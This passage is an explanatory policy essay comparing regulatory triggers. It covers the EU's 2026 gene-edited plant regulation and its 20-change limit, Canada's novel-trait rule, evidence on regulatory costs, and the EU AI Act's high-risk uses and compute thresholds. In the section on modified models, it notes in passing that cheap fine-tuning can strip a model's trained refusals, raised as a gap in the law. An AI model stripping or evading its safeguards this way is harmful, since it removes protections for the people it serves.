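| Plant | 2001 directive, as the Court read it in 2018 | July 2023 proposal | 2026 regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small deletion made by radiation | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| Same deletion made by gene editing | Full GMO rules | Category 1 | Category 1 |
| Edit of two letters for herbicide tolerance | Full GMO rules | Category 1 | Category 2 |
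| Foreign gene inserted with an editing tool | Full GMO rules | Full GMO rules | Full GMO rules |

The edited tomato with five missing DNA letters passes easily. It has one permitted change, or two if officials count both copies of the gene, and no excluded trait. Its developer must still show that no foreign DNA remains, because scientists often make an edit by inserting the gene for the cutting enzyme into the plant and removing it afterwards by crossing. Removing the gene this way is harder in plants that growers propagate from cuttings or tubers, and in trees that take years to flower. Leftover bacterial DNA like that in the hornless cattle would exclude a plant from the reform. The non-browning mushroom that APHIS cleared in under six months could not qualify either, because a mushroom is a fungus and the reform covers only plants.

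A developer could make the herbicide-tolerant plant by changing two letters in the gene for an enzyme that a weedkiller attacks, so that the weedkiller no longer harms the crop. This genetic change is as modest as the tomato's. Under the 2023 proposal, the plant would have been in category 1, since herbicide tolerance only disqualified category 2 plants from certain incentives, such as faster risk assessment. The final law puts it in category 2, where it needs authorisation, labelling and tracing. Legislators were concerned that careless use of such crops breeds resistant weeds and increases spraying, though they acknowledged in the recitals that this happens "regardless of the breeding technique". A crop with the same tolerance from radiation breeding remains exempt, so the trait affects a plant's status under the new rule only when the breeder has used a new technique.

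The third plant, say a maize with a gene from a bacterium, is not in category 2 either. Because it contains DNA from a species that maize cannot cross with, it falls outside the reform even if an editing tool put the gene in exactly the right place and made no other change. Legislators thought that foreign genes might carry particular risks and saw no sign that the existing rules for them needed adapting. A cultivated potato with a disease-resistance gene from a wild potato could qualify for category 1, even if the inserted gene were thousands of letters long, because breeders could have introduced it by crossing.

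The Parliament's press release was only partly right to describe the reform as a shift towards regulating plants by their final genetic make-up instead of how breeders made them. Technique still determines which plants have to take the test, and nobody counts the mutations in a plant bred with radiation. The test examines the plant's DNA, which is a property of the product, but not how the plant behaves in a field or when eaten. Only the two excluded traits are product-based triggers in the usual sense.

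### The argument over the number 20

ANSES examined the proposed test in November 2023. It understood that the Commission wanted a limit to keep complex plants, such as the low-gluten wheat, out of category 1, but it found no justification for setting it at 20. In its technical paper, the Commission had cited 30 to 100 mutations per plant after random mutagenesis. ANSES replied that the number depends on the strength of the treatment and that breeders later remove many of those mutations.

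It also doubted that a count of genetic changes could measure what conventional breeding can achieve. Its best example is a tomato with extra GABA, a compound that occurs naturally in tomatoes. To produce it, scientists had to put a stop signal at a precise point in one gene, so that the plant would make an enzyme without the part that restrains it. An earlier search of 4,588 lines of mutated tomatoes had found two mutations in that gene, but neither was in a position to have this effect. The edited tomato passes the test because it has only one change, even though conventional breeders would struggle to obtain it. A plant with 25 changes might fail even if all of them exist in related varieties and a breeder could combine them by crossing.

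The limit on the length of insertions has a similar problem, because a shorter insertion can do more damage than a longer one. Cells read the protein-coding part of a gene in groups of three letters. Inserting three letters may add only one building block to the protein, while inserting one letter shifts every group after it and usually ruins the protein. Some of the sequences that switch genes on and off are also shorter than the 20-letter limit.

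In its opinion, published in January, ANSES (2024) also criticized the Commission more broadly for assuming, without evidence, that plants with similar amounts of genetic change carry similar risks. ANSES concluded that risk does not rise in proportion to the number of changes. It wanted the criteria to take account of the plant's characteristics and possible risks, as a product-based trigger would.

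The Parliament asked EFSA to respond. Mullins, Bresson and colleagues (2024), in *Scientific opinion on the ANSES analysis of Annex I*, agreed that the choice of 20 was a "risk management decision" and not a scientific finding. But they considered it conservative, and used ANSES's own sources to show why. At a rate of one mutation per 100 million letters in each generation, a genome of about 2.5 billion letters, roughly the size of maize's, acquires

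(2.5 × 10^9) × 10^-8 = 25 mutations

without any help from a scientist. The panel gave the range as 20 to 30.

This comparison uses the high end of the published mutation rates. The low end is a hundred times lower and would give one new mutation every four generations. The panel's other comparison depends less on which rate is used. Random mutagenesis raises the rate by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, so even the lowest figures give about 250 mutations per plant. EU law exempts such plants without requiring a count of their mutations.

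The panel accepted that an insertion's function cannot be determined from its length, and added that the same is true of mutations in conventionally bred plants. It wrote that the criteria were not meant to define levels of risk. It relied for that on its earlier opinions, in which it had found no additional hazards from these techniques compared with conventional breeding.

The two agencies were partly answering different questions. EFSA's panel showed that conventional plants contain changes of these types and in these numbers. ANSES asked whether conventional breeding could plausibly produce the particular combination of changes in an edited plant, and what that combination would do. Most of 20 random mutations have no noticeable effect, whereas a breeder chooses 20 edits for their effects. ANSES seems right that counting changes cannot capture this difference. But the edited plant is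 not necessarily more dangerous, since breeders also choose which random mutations to keep.

The American committees of 1989 and 2002 disagreed about whether the risks of conventional breeding are acceptable, and the same question underlies the reform. *Plants derived from new genomic techniques* (2023), ANSES's summary of its opinion, describes the proposal as an extension of a choice that legislators made in 2001. They did not require breeders to document the risks of conventional plants, and the reform treats edited plants that resemble them the same way. Anyone who accepts the 2001 choice has little reason to object to the reform.

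The dispute continued after EFSA's reply. *The Potential of NGTs to Overcome Constraints in Plant Breeding*, a paper from November 2025, again found no scientific justification for the limit of 20 and argued that the location of a change in the genome matters at least as much as its type and size.

The final text addresses some of the criticism. It drops the term "targeted site", which both agencies had wanted clarified, and adds a limit of three changes per protein-coding sequence. ANSES had also asked for limits that depend on genome size, especially for polyploid plants, which have more than two sets of chromosomes. Legislators adjusted the limit for the number of chromosome sets, but not for the size of each set.

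Bread wheat has six sets of chromosomes, so with that adjustment its limit appears to be 6 × 20 = 120 changes. If the low-gluten wheat has one change in each of 35 genes, and each gene is present on both chromosomes of a pair, the total is 70. The Commission used this plant to illustrate the need for a limit, but on the count alone it would now seem to pass. This could change, because the Commission has yet to settle the details of how developers must demonstrate compliance. ANSES had recognized that setting a limit for polyploid plants is difficult. An edit often has to change every version of a gene in these plants to have any effect, which is a reason to raise the limit, but conventional breeding is very unlikely to produce matching mutations in all of them, which is a reason not to.

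Crossing weakens the limit further. The offspring of two category 1 plants stay in category 1 without a new check, as long as nobody edits them again. A breeder could cross two plants that are each at the limit and select offspring with nearly twice the permitted number of changes. This fits the idea behind the law, since crossing is conventional breeding. But the limit then restricts only the edits a developer may make before a single verification, not the total a plant may eventually accumulate.

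Like a compute threshold in AI law, the limit of 20 is based on something officials can count but that is only loosely connected to risk. It has greater consequences than a screening threshold, because a plant that passes avoids GMO risk assessment entirely. Under general law, food from a category 1 plant still needs a safety assessment as a "novel food" if its composition has changed enough to affect its nutritional value or its level of undesirable substances, and authorities keep their emergency powers over food and seed. These rules can catch some of the dangerous plants that pass the limit, but they are less useful against plants that spread or harm wildlife than against those that are unsafe to eat.

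### Labels, organic farming and patents

Consumer choice was one of the original reasons for the process trigger, and the reform gives it less weight. Seed and other planting material from category 1 plants must carry the label "NGT-1" and an identification number, and the Commission will list the plants in a public database. Food made from them needs no such label, so farmers can find out how a variety originated but shoppers cannot tell from the packaging. A statement published in EUbusiness' *New GMOs* (2026) on the day of the final vote accused the Parliament of failing to protect farmers, consumers and breeders.

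Organic food will be the main option for people who want to avoid edited plants. Organic farmers may not use category 1 plants, at least until legislators have further considered whether the techniques fit organic principles. But accidental or technically unavoidable traces will not count as a breach. Because edited plants are hard to detect, a stricter rule would have been difficult to apply, and organic growers will depend heavily on seed labels.

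The patent dispute arises because the law treats category 1 plants as conventional but still allows patents on them. EU patent law excludes plants bred purely by crossing and selection, but it allows patents on plants made by technical means. Managing IP's *EU provisionally approves framework for new genomic technique plants from 2028* notes that the negotiators kept this possibility. According to The Brussels Times' *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels* (2026), traits or sequences that occur in nature or result from biological processes will not be patentable.

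A plant can be as safe as a conventional one and still be somebody's invention, so the two treatments are consistent. But small breeders have reason to worry, because they normally use one another's varieties to develop new ones, and a patent may require them to get a licence first. Farmers worry about being sued if pollen carries a patented trait into their fields. If a breeder finds the same mutation by conventional means, a laboratory may be unable to show that the plant did not come from the patented one. Patents on such plants must state that they do not cover conventionally bred plants with the same characteristics, but a breeder might still need good records to show that a plant was conventionally bred.

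Legislators mostly dealt with patents by requiring disclosure. A developer who applies for category 1 status must list the relevant patents it knows of. If the developer holds any of them, it must also state whether it is willing to license them on fair terms. Other patent holders may make the same statement voluntarily. Nobody checks the information, and a refusal to license does not affect whether the plant qualifies. The Commission must also set up an expert group, oversee a code of conduct on licensing, and study the effects of patents one year after the first products reach the market. If it finds serious barriers, it is to propose legislation where appropriate, so any binding limits on how companies use these patents are some years away.

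### From the provisional deal to 2028

Negotiators for the Parliament and the Council reached a provisional agreement on 4 December 2025. Member states endorsed it on 19 December, and the Parliament's environment committee followed on 28 January 2026. The Council adopted its formal position in April, and the Parliament approved that text unchanged on 17 June 2026. The law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1388, bears that date. It entered into force on 16 July 2026, but its main provisions apply only from 17 July 2028. Until then the 2018 ruling still applies, and a developer needs full GMO authorisation to sell the edited tomato in the EU.

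The delay gives the Commission time to write the detailed rules. It asked the public for evidence between 31 August and 28 September 2026. According to its *Implementation Strategy For Regulation (EU) 2026/1388*, it plans to publish a draft on the verification procedure in the second quarter of 2027 and adopt the final version in early 2028. The Commission can also amend the equivalence criteria later, including the number 20, without a new law. It must first publish a report showing that the criteria no longer reflect what happens in nature or conventional breeding. The amended criteria must still select plants with a similar potential risk. This makes the test easier to update than the 2001 exemption, which stayed tied to the techniques of its time.

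England changed its law sooner, with its Precision Breeding Act of 2023. The name reflects British official usage, and the *Explanatory Memorandum for European Union Legislation* (2026) from Defra, the UK's environment and farming ministry, describes the EU's new genomic techniques as "modern precision breeding methods".

The EU has no comparable route for edited animals or microorganisms. *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2024), a review since revised to cover the new law, lists both gaps among the reform's remaining limitations. The virus-resistant pig that the FDA approved in 2025 would still need EU authorisation as a GMO, although its developer only removed part of one of the pig's own genes.

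## Canada's trait rule, and the evidence on what different triggers cost

In the EU and the United States, a plant bred with radiation or chemicals is exempt from the review that a genetically modified plant may need, however unusual its traits. Canada has no such exemption. Part V of its Seeds Regulations, which took effect in December 1996, covers "plants with novel traits". Anyone who wants to grow such a plant outdoors, even in a field trial, needs authorisation from the Canadian Food Inspection Agency (CFIA), whether the trait came from gene transfer, mutagenesis or ordinary crossing.

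Canada's *Seeds Regulations* define a novel trait as one that someone has intentionally selected, created or introduced through a specific genetic change, and that is not "substantially equivalent", in its use and safety, to any characteristic of the same species already cultivated in Canada. Equivalence depends on five risks: whether the plant could become a weed, pass genes to its relatives, encourage plant pests, harm other organisms (including people) or reduce biodiversity. CFIA considers the same five when it assesses the plant, so the trigger and the assessment concern the same risks, which is often not true in the American and European systems.

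### One herbicide-tolerant canola under three regimes

Imidazolinone herbicides kill plants by blocking an enzyme the plants need to make certain amino acids. In the 1980s and 1990s the seed company Pioneer Hi-Bred developed canola (a form of oilseed rape) that survives these herbicides. Its breeders soaked immature pollen cells in a chemical that causes mutations, then grew the cells on a medium containing the herbicide, so that only tolerant ones survived. They grew whole plants from those cells. In one of the two original lines, the enzyme differed from the normal version by a single amino acid, and neither line contained foreign DNA.

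Canadian officials assessed the canola in 1995, under guidelines that preceded the regulations. According to CFIA's *Decision Document DD95-03*, Pioneer supplied data from 21 locations on characteristics such as seed production, flowering and disease. The officials found that tolerance gave the plants no advantage where nobody sprayed imidazolinones. The trait could spread to a related species that is sometimes a weed, but farmers could kill the hybrids mechanically or with other herbicides. Officials therefore allowed unrestricted planting. A separate food review, summarised in Health Canada's *Novel food information*, also raised no objection.

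Whether a plant needed this assessment did not depend on the technique used to make it. CFIA's *Decision Document DD95-01* (March 1995) covered a canola with an inserted gene for tolerance to another herbicide, glufosinate. CFIA later assessed an imidazolinone-tolerant canola that the chemical company BASF had made by site-directed mutagenesis.

The officials did warn in 1995 that if farmers adopted several herbicide-tolerant crops, self-sown canola might accumulate tolerances to different herbicides. The weed scientist Linda Hall and colleagues reported in *Weed Science* in 2000 that this had happened in an Alberta field, where canola had acquired multiple tolerances through pollen from different varieties. Two seedlings tolerated glyphosate, glufosinate and imidazolinones. Canada's trait rule had brought these varieties under review, but officials had left the problem to farm advisers.

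In the United States, the mutant canola needed no review under part 340, which applied only to organisms made with recombinant DNA techniques. The EPA regulated the herbicide but not the plant.

The EU exempted most such plants too, though litigation over oilseed rape and sunflower varieties with similar traits lasted years. ANSES's *Utilisation des variétés rendues tolérantes aux herbicides cultivées en France* (2020) explains that mutagenesis varieties only had to meet the seed catalogue's rules, which require a variety to be distinct, stable, sufficiently uniform and worth growing. None of these rules concerns the variety's effect on weeds. By 2017 herbicide-tolerant varieties, including some from ordinary crossing, covered about 160,000 hectares of sunflowers in France, or 27% of the crop, and about 30,000 hectares of oilseed rape. Farmers had good reasons to use them, such as controlling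 ragweed, an invasive plant with allergenic pollen. But an earlier expert review had warned of increased herbicide use and resistant weeds, and when ANSES tried to check for these effects, some databases did not record where the tolerant varieties were grown.

After the EU Court's 2018 ruling, France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, decided in February 2020 that random mutagenesis of cells in a laboratory dish was a newer technique than mutagenesis of whole plants, and so was not exempt. Pioneer's Canadian method was of this kind. According to *Confédération paysanne and Others* (Szpunar, 2022), an advocate general's opinion for the EU Court, the French government drafted rules to remove the affected varieties from the catalogue, but the European Commission objected, with support from eight member states. The campaigners who had brought the case argued that growing a plant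 from cultured cells itself causes further mutations.

The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected the distinction in February 2023. Under its ruling, *Techniques of genetic modification* (2023), a variation on an old technique loses the exemption if it is likely to cause genetic changes of a different kind or at a different rate, but the effects of cell culture alone are not enough. The Conseil d'État applied this ruling in *N° 451264* (2024). It also ordered the state to pay €50,000 because the government still had no adequate plan for tracing herbicide-tolerant seed to the field. Nine years of litigation over technique had not solved that problem, which comes from the trait.

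The table shows the position in late 2026 for a canola with a new, commercially useful herbicide tolerance.

| How the breeder produced the tolerance | Canada (CFIA) | United States (USDA) | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical mutagenesis | Authorisation, with a 60-day review | No part 340 review | Seed-catalogue rules |
| Gene editing, no foreign DNA | Authorisation, with a 60-day review | Usually no part 340 review | Full GMO rules |
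| Inserted foreign gene | Authorisation, with a fuller assessment | Part 340 review if the breeder used plant-pest DNA | Full GMO rules |

### Deciding what is novel

A breeder may not know whether her plant's trait is novel, even though she knows whether she used CRISPR. Guidance from CFIA (2009) set two tests for novelty. The trait had to be new to cultivated populations of the species in Canada, and the plant had to have the potential for a significant negative effect on the environment. A trait present in Canadian crops before December 1996 was not new, even if a breeder recovered it from an heirloom variety. The trait rule therefore had a cut-off date, much like the EU's exemption for mutagenesis methods established by 2001.

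Traits that vary by degree were harder to classify. CFIA accepted that a 20% increase in yield might have no effect on the environment, while a 20% increase in herbicide tolerance might require special management. It could not offer an explicit rule for all such traits, so it told breeders to compare the plant with a suitable Canadian variety on all five concerns and to contact the agency if they found a difference on any of them. Breeders who were confident that there was no significant difference did not have to tell anyone, but CFIA could demand their reasons at any time. A breeder might therefore need field data to find out whether the law applied.

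Gene editing made the uncertainty worse, and breeders asked for clearer guidance. The American Seed Trade Association (2021) welcomed Canada's plans to clarify what counted as novel. Health Canada revised its food guidance in 2022 to list the features that make a food from a new plant novel. These include foreign DNA, higher levels of a known toxin or allergen, and an important nutritional change, but not the use of gene editing alone.

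In May 2023, CFIA followed with two fixed triggers for environmental release (CFIA, 2023). Plants always need authorisation if they contain foreign DNA or have a new, commercially viable herbicide tolerance. For any other trait, breeders still have to judge whether it could do significant harm. CFIA found no risk inherent in gene editing that would justify reviewing every edited plant, and said it would regulate edited plants by their traits, like other products of breeding.

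The herbicide trigger fits the trait principle well, since the trait itself creates the weed problem. By then, CFIA had assessed more than 90 herbicide-tolerant plants, more than 25 of them from conventional breeding, which it defines to include mutagenesis. A rule based on gene transfer would have missed those conventionally bred plants, so they are perhaps the clearest measure of what Canada's rule adds.

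The foreign-DNA trigger is harder to defend on the same principle. CFIA says that more than 25 years of assessments led it to treat plants with foreign DNA as not equivalent to conventional ones, but it does not explain why a harmless inserted gene should always need a review when a harmless edit does not. The trigger is easy to apply, which is presumably much of its appeal. With it, Canada has partly replaced a judgement about risk with a proxy that depends heavily on how the breeder made the plant.

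CFIA also relies on breeders' own screening. It notes that a programme may start with 8,000 to 12,000 plants and keep two to four, discarding those that perform badly. This would catch many plants with visible defects, but it protects less well against harms that a seed buyer would not notice, such as gene flow to a wild relative.

The trigger is as broad as before, but it now brings a lighter review and fewer obligations. Under CFIA's *Assessment Criteria for Determining Environmental Safety of Plants with Novel Traits* (1994), as revised in May 2026, the agency reviews herbicide-tolerant plants without foreign DNA within 60 days if it already has a reference document on the species. In 2023 CFIA said that authorisation was conditional on a plan for managing herbicide tolerance. The revised directive no longer routinely requires one, though CFIA may ask for a plan if the plant is unusually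 weedy or could pass genes to troublesome relatives.

### What the cost and time studies measure

Critics of process triggers often argue from cost, and they most often cite a figure of $136 million. In 2011, the consultancy Phillips McDougall surveyed large crop biotechnology companies on what it cost to discover, develop and get approval for a new trait introduced between 2008 and 2012. This work took about 13 years on average. The study was paid for by CropLife International, the industry's trade association, whose members gain from lighter regulation. The companies supplied their own figures, which outsiders can't check.

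Even if the $136 million figure is accurate, regulatory testing and registration made up only $35.1 million of it, or about 26%. Without them, the average trait would still have cost about $101 million. In a 2022 update for CropLife, the consultancy AgbioInvestor put the total for more recent traits at $115 million and the average development time at 16.5 years. The regulatory part had risen to about $43 million, or 37.6%. A regulatory cost of that size is a burden for any company and probably prohibitive for a university with a disease-resistant variety of a minor crop.

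But neither survey can show how much of the burden comes from the trigger. Both covered inserted traits from large companies that sell worldwide. The 2011 survey assumed a trait would be approved for growing in at least two countries and for import in at least five, so the costs for one trait could include compliance with American, Canadian and European rules. Neither survey had a comparison group of similar traits that had avoided regulation. A developer might save most of the $35.1 million if a new trigger exempted its plant, but might save nothing if the plant stayed covered.

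Approval times do not match the product and process labels either. *Trends in Approval Times for Genetically Engineered Crops in the United States and the European Union* (2017), an academic study by the economists Richard Smart, Matthias Blum and Justus Wesseler, found that EU approvals between 1996 and 2015 took 1,763 days on average, or just under five years. American approvals averaged 1,321 days up to 1997 but 2,467 days, nearly seven years, from 1998 to 2015. On these figures, the United States, which professed to regulate products, was slower after 1997 than the EU, which openly regulated process.

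This comparison does not show that process triggers are faster. The American count began with field trials, while the European one began with an application, and most EU approvals were for importing a crop, not growing it. The comparison also included only engineered crops that had gone through the full procedure. A trigger mainly affects plants near its boundary, and these are missing from the data, since neither exempt plants nor those that breeders abandoned because of the rules have an approval time.

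### Argentina's edited plants

In 2015 Argentina became the first country to adopt a procedure for deciding whether products of newer breeding techniques count as GMOs. A developer describes the product, and the biosafety commission decides whether the final organism contains a new combination of genetic material. If it does not, GMO law does not apply. Developers can ask while the plant is still a design and learn its likely status before spending much money.

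*Gene Editing Regulation and Innovation Economics* (Whelan, Gutti and Lema, 2020) compared the edited and similar products that developers submitted in the procedure's first four years with the GMOs that Argentina had already cleared for the market. The edited products came from a more varied group of developers, led by small and medium-sized companies and public research institutions, while most of the GMOs came from multinationals. They also covered more kinds of organism and trait, and seemed to be moving towards the market faster. The authors called the analysis preliminary.

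Two of the three authors worked in the government's biotechnology directorate. According to his speaker profile in *Experience from Argentina and LATAM countries*, Martin Lema had led the commission in issuing the regulation that the paper evaluates. He and his colleagues knew the cases well, but they were in effect evaluating their own work.

A bigger problem is that the design compares early-stage projects with finished ones. Submitting a product for an early decision is much cheaper than completing GMO approval, and many of the small developers' projects may never reach a farm. CRISPR is also cheaper and easier than the methods behind most of the GMOs, so small laboratories might have taken up editing under almost any rule. A fairer test would follow similar editing projects in countries with different rules, before and after one of them changed its trigger. The EU may provide such a test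 when its reform applies in 2028.

In a later conference presentation, Lema (2023) made the stronger claim that most of the firms he described had started "after/because" of local or regional regulation, and that all still existed because of it. A list of surviving firms cannot show whether regulation led to their founding or only came before it. Lema also listed European and Chinese policies, and competition from multinationals, as influences on what the firms develop. An Argentine exemption is worth less to a company whose export customers still treat the plant as a GMO.

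### A review based on novelty

The US National Academies considered both safety and regulation in *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016). The Burroughs Wellcome Fund, the Gordon and Betty Moore Foundation, the New Venture Fund, USDA and the National Academy of Sciences funded the report. The committee examined more than 900 publications and found no substantiated evidence that the engineered crops then on sale posed greater risks to human health than conventional ones, and no conclusive evidence that they had caused environmental problems. It did find that resistant weeds and insects were a serious agricultural problem, and it warned that subtle or long-term effects are hard to detect.

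This record is reassuring about the crops people had been growing and eating, most of which tolerated herbicides or resisted insects, but it is weaker evidence about new traits. It also does not show what would have happened without review, because regulators had reviewed many of those crops before sale.

The committee wanted regulators to base testing decisions on a plant's novelty and potential hazard, whatever technique the breeder used. It proposed comparing a new plant's chemical make-up and gene activity with those of existing varieties. The plant would need further safety tests only if it fell outside the normal range in ways that were worrying or unexplained. This is similar to Canada's approach, but with laboratory measurements to support the judgement of equivalence. Somebody would still have to decide how wide the normal range is and which unexplained differences matter. The committee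 acknowledged that the methods and reference data needed further development.

### Is product versus process a false choice?

Alan McHughen, a plant geneticist who bred an engineered flax in Canada, defends product triggers in *A Critical Assessment of Regulatory Triggers for Products of Biotechnology* (2016). He argues that hazards come from an organism's traits, so regulators who follow a rule based on technique will examine harmless plants and overlook dangerous ones. The canola case supports his argument, since farmers face much the same weed problem whether the tolerance came from a chemical or an editing tool.

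But a regulator can only judge traits that someone has found. FDA scientists found the stray bacterial DNA in the hornless cattle because the agency was interested in edited animals as a class. Technique can be a reasonable guide to where to look for unintended changes. McHughen's argument is much stronger against using technique to decide how much testing a plant ultimately needs.

Gary Marchant and Yvonne Stevens, legal scholars at Arizona State University, emphasise the durability of rules in *A New Window of Opportunity to Reject Process-Based Biotechnology Regulation* (2015). They expected gene editing to make the division between transgenic and conventional plants unworkable, and recommended rules based on the novelty and risk of each trait. The French dispute over cells in a dish, which began the year they published, is an extreme example of the problem they described. Canada already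 had the kind of system they wanted, but it still had to rewrite its guidance when gene editing arrived. The regulation itself did not change, which is an advantage over the EU's directive, but breeders could not tell from the regulation alone what they had to do.

In *Reboot the Debate on Genetic Engineering* (2016), Jennifer Kuzma, a policy scholar at North Carolina State University, rejects the framing of the debate as product versus process. She points out that actual regulatory systems use both, and that people who argue about the trigger often really disagree about how much regulation there should be. Calling one's own side "science-based" hides that disagreement, because science cannot determine how much risk or uncertainty a society should accept.

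American practice bears out Kuzma's account. Supporters of the product principle have mostly used it to argue for exempting engineered plants, and much less often for reviewing mutant ones. Canada, by contrast, reviews both. Her account also helps explain why the 1989 and 2002 Academy committees disagreed over conventional crops.

Still, people who agree on how much regulation they want can disagree about where to apply it. If an agency has the staff for only twenty assessments a year, its trigger determines whether it assesses a herbicide-tolerant canola made by chemical mutation or a gene-edited mushroom that browns more slowly.

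## The EU AI Act: a list of uses, with a compute line for general-purpose models

In April 2021, the European Commission concluded that EU law on modified organisms did not suit gene editing. The same month, it proposed a law on artificial intelligence with a different kind of trigger. A developer's duties depended mainly on what a system was for, and hardly at all on how capable it was or how the developer had built it. Technique mattered only in deciding which systems the law covered, because the draft defined AI by a list of methods such as machine learning. Legislators later replaced that list with a general description of systems that infer from their inputs how to produce outputs.

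### Banned uses and high-risk uses

The European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) kept this design. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring and, except for medical or safety reasons, emotion recognition at work or in schools. It allows a much larger group of "high-risk" systems on conditions. The provider, roughly the company that sells the system under its own name, must manage the risks, check the training data, keep records and make human oversight possible.

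An AI system can be high-risk in two ways under *Article 6*. It may be a product, or a safety component of one, that an independent body has to assess under EU product-safety law, as with many medical devices. Or it may have one of the uses listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including border control and education. The listed uses include marking exams, scoring people's credit and filtering job applications.

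The European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* explains that classification depends on a system's intended purpose, which the provider specifies. Face-matching software is outside the list if a company sells it for unlocking phones, but on it if the company sells it to police for picking suspects out of a crowd. A trigger based on use still works when the technique changes. The recruitment entry covers software that ranks applicants whether it uses a decision tree or a language model, so legislators did not have to rewrite the entry, whereas they did have to rewrite the rules for edited plants.

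Its weakness is that the provider writes the description. The Act limits evasion by counting advertisements and sales material as evidence of purpose, so a company can't market a tool to recruiters and disclaim recruitment in the manual.

The 2021 proposal treated every system with a listed use as high-risk. Legislators thought this was too broad, and Article 6(3) now exempts a system that poses no significant risk of harm because its task is minor. It might perform a narrow procedural task, improve work a person has already finished, check past decisions for unusual patterns, or prepare material for somebody else's assessment. The exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people, which are always high-risk if their use is listed.

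Providers decide for themselves whether their system qualifies for the exemption. They must write down their reasoning and register the system, and national authorities can ask to see the assessment. Canadian plant breeders make a similar judgement about whether a trait is novel, but they don't have to register anything if they are confident that it isn't. The law firm Freshfields reads the Commission's 2026 draft guidelines as leaving little room to split a system into exempt pieces, because a component has to be genuinely separable and must not contribute to the high-risk purpose.

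### Why general-purpose models did not fit

A language model that can draft a contract, write code and rank job applicants has no single intended purpose. This became an urgent problem when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while the Act was still under negotiation. Classifying such models as high-risk because somebody might put them to a listed use would have covered nearly all of them. Waiting until somebody did so would have placed the duties on companies such as a small firm selling a hiring tool, which knows little about how another company trained the underlying model. It would also have missed dangers outside the listed uses, such as help with breaking into computers.

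In 2023 the Parliament pressed for binding duties on the makers of general-purpose models, while France, Germany and Italy preferred codes of conduct. The December 2023 compromise added a separate chapter with two levels of duty.

The lower level applies to any general-purpose AI model on the EU market. Its provider must document the model for the authorities and for firms that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. The Act defines a general-purpose model by its capabilities, requiring that the model display "significant generality" and competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks.

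In its guidelines of July 2025, the European Commission decided that it could not list the tasks and used compute instead. A model presumptively qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text, speech, or images or video from text. The Commission chose the number to match a model with a billion parameters trained on a large amount of data. By the approximation C ≈ 6 × P × D, such a model reaches the line at

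10^23 ÷ (6 × 10^9) ≈ 1.7 × 10^13 tokens,

or about 17 trillion. The Commission had proposed a different value in its public consultation. It changed it after deciding that several of its smaller examples were academic or non-profit research models, and so were a poor guide to what the Act should cover.

The compute line is only indicative. A speech-transcription model trained with 10^24 FLOP is above the line but is not a general-purpose model, because it performs only one task. An unusually versatile model counts as general-purpose even if its training compute is below the line.

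### The systemic-risk tier, step by step

The upper level covers general-purpose models "with systemic risk". Providers must also test these models, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must assess and reduce the risks the models pose across the EU, report serious incidents, and protect the models and their hardware against attack. Providers can follow a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply.

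The legal test for this level is capability. Under *Article 51*, a model qualifies if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Commission says in its guidelines that this standard is not fixed, so it rises as the most advanced models improve.

The Act treats training compute as evidence of capability. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold or of learning that the model will pass it. The Commission expects companies to estimate the total before a large training run starts, so it can hear about a model months before anyone can test it.

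A provider can contest the presumption under Article 52, but it bears the burden of proof. It might submit actual or forecast benchmark results to show that the model is not among the most advanced. The Commission will also consider how far above the line the model is. A model at 1.2 × 10^25 therefore has a better chance than one at 2 × 10^26, and the chance should improve as the most advanced models get better. Submitting arguments does not suspend the provider's duties. A provider also cannot escape them by pointing to its safeguards, because the Commission regards safeguards as a way of managing the risk, not as evidence that it is absent.

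The Commission can also designate a model below the compute line, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It must consider the criteria in Annex XIII. Some describe how the developer made the model, including the number of parameters, the training data and the compute. Others concern capability, including benchmark results, autonomy and access to tools. The rest measure reach, and the Act presumes a high impact on the market once a model is available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Reach is the only part of the tier that depends on neither training nor capability, since even a mediocre model could be widely adopted. A provider can ask for a reassessment six months after designation if it has new reasons.

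The American plant-pest rule had a similar structure, with pest risk as the legal concern and pest DNA as the evidence, but regulators could learn almost nothing about the finished plant from that evidence. They can learn more about a model from its compute, though perhaps less than they could in 2023. The Act requires the Commission to update the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, but it is still 10^25 in the consolidated text of July 2026.

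### Modified models and the one-third rule

Companies often adapt models that somebody else trained. If every small adjustment made them providers, thousands of firms would need to document models they barely understand. The Commission therefore treats a modifier as a new provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate that figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other model.

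The rule has odd results for the largest models. For the 405-billion-parameter example, which took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, the limit is nearly 1.3 × 10^25. A company could use 1.2 × 10^25 on further training without becoming a provider, although a new model trained with that much compute would be presumed to be in the top tier. The Commission chose a relative limit because training on the same amount of new data takes more compute for a bigger model. That makes the limit fair between large and small models, but not a good measure of danger. Fine-tuning with a tiny fraction of the original compute can remove a model's trained refusals, and under the indicative test whoever does this has no duties as a provider. The Commission acknowledged that few modifications currently reach a third of the original compute, and called the criterion "primarily forward-looking".

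### Three systems under the Act

The table applies both parts of the law to invented examples.

| Example | Training compute (FLOP) | Duties for the model | Duties for the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| CV-screening tool on a small model | 3.6 × 10^22 | Probably none | High-risk duties from December 2027 |
| General chatbot on a very large model | 3.8 × 10^25 | Both levels | Telling users that they are dealing with AI |
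| Capable model distilled from a larger one | 6.3 × 10^24 | Lower level, unless the Commission designates it | Depends on the use |

The screening tool runs on a model with 3 billion parameters, trained on 2 trillion tokens, which is too small to count as general-purpose under the indicative test. But the tool is high-risk regardless of the model's size, because filtering job applications is on the Annex III list. Article 6(3) would not exempt it, because scoring candidates influences the hiring decision and involves profiling them. A program that only copied dates and job titles from CVs into a standard form might qualify for the exemption as performing a narrow procedural task.

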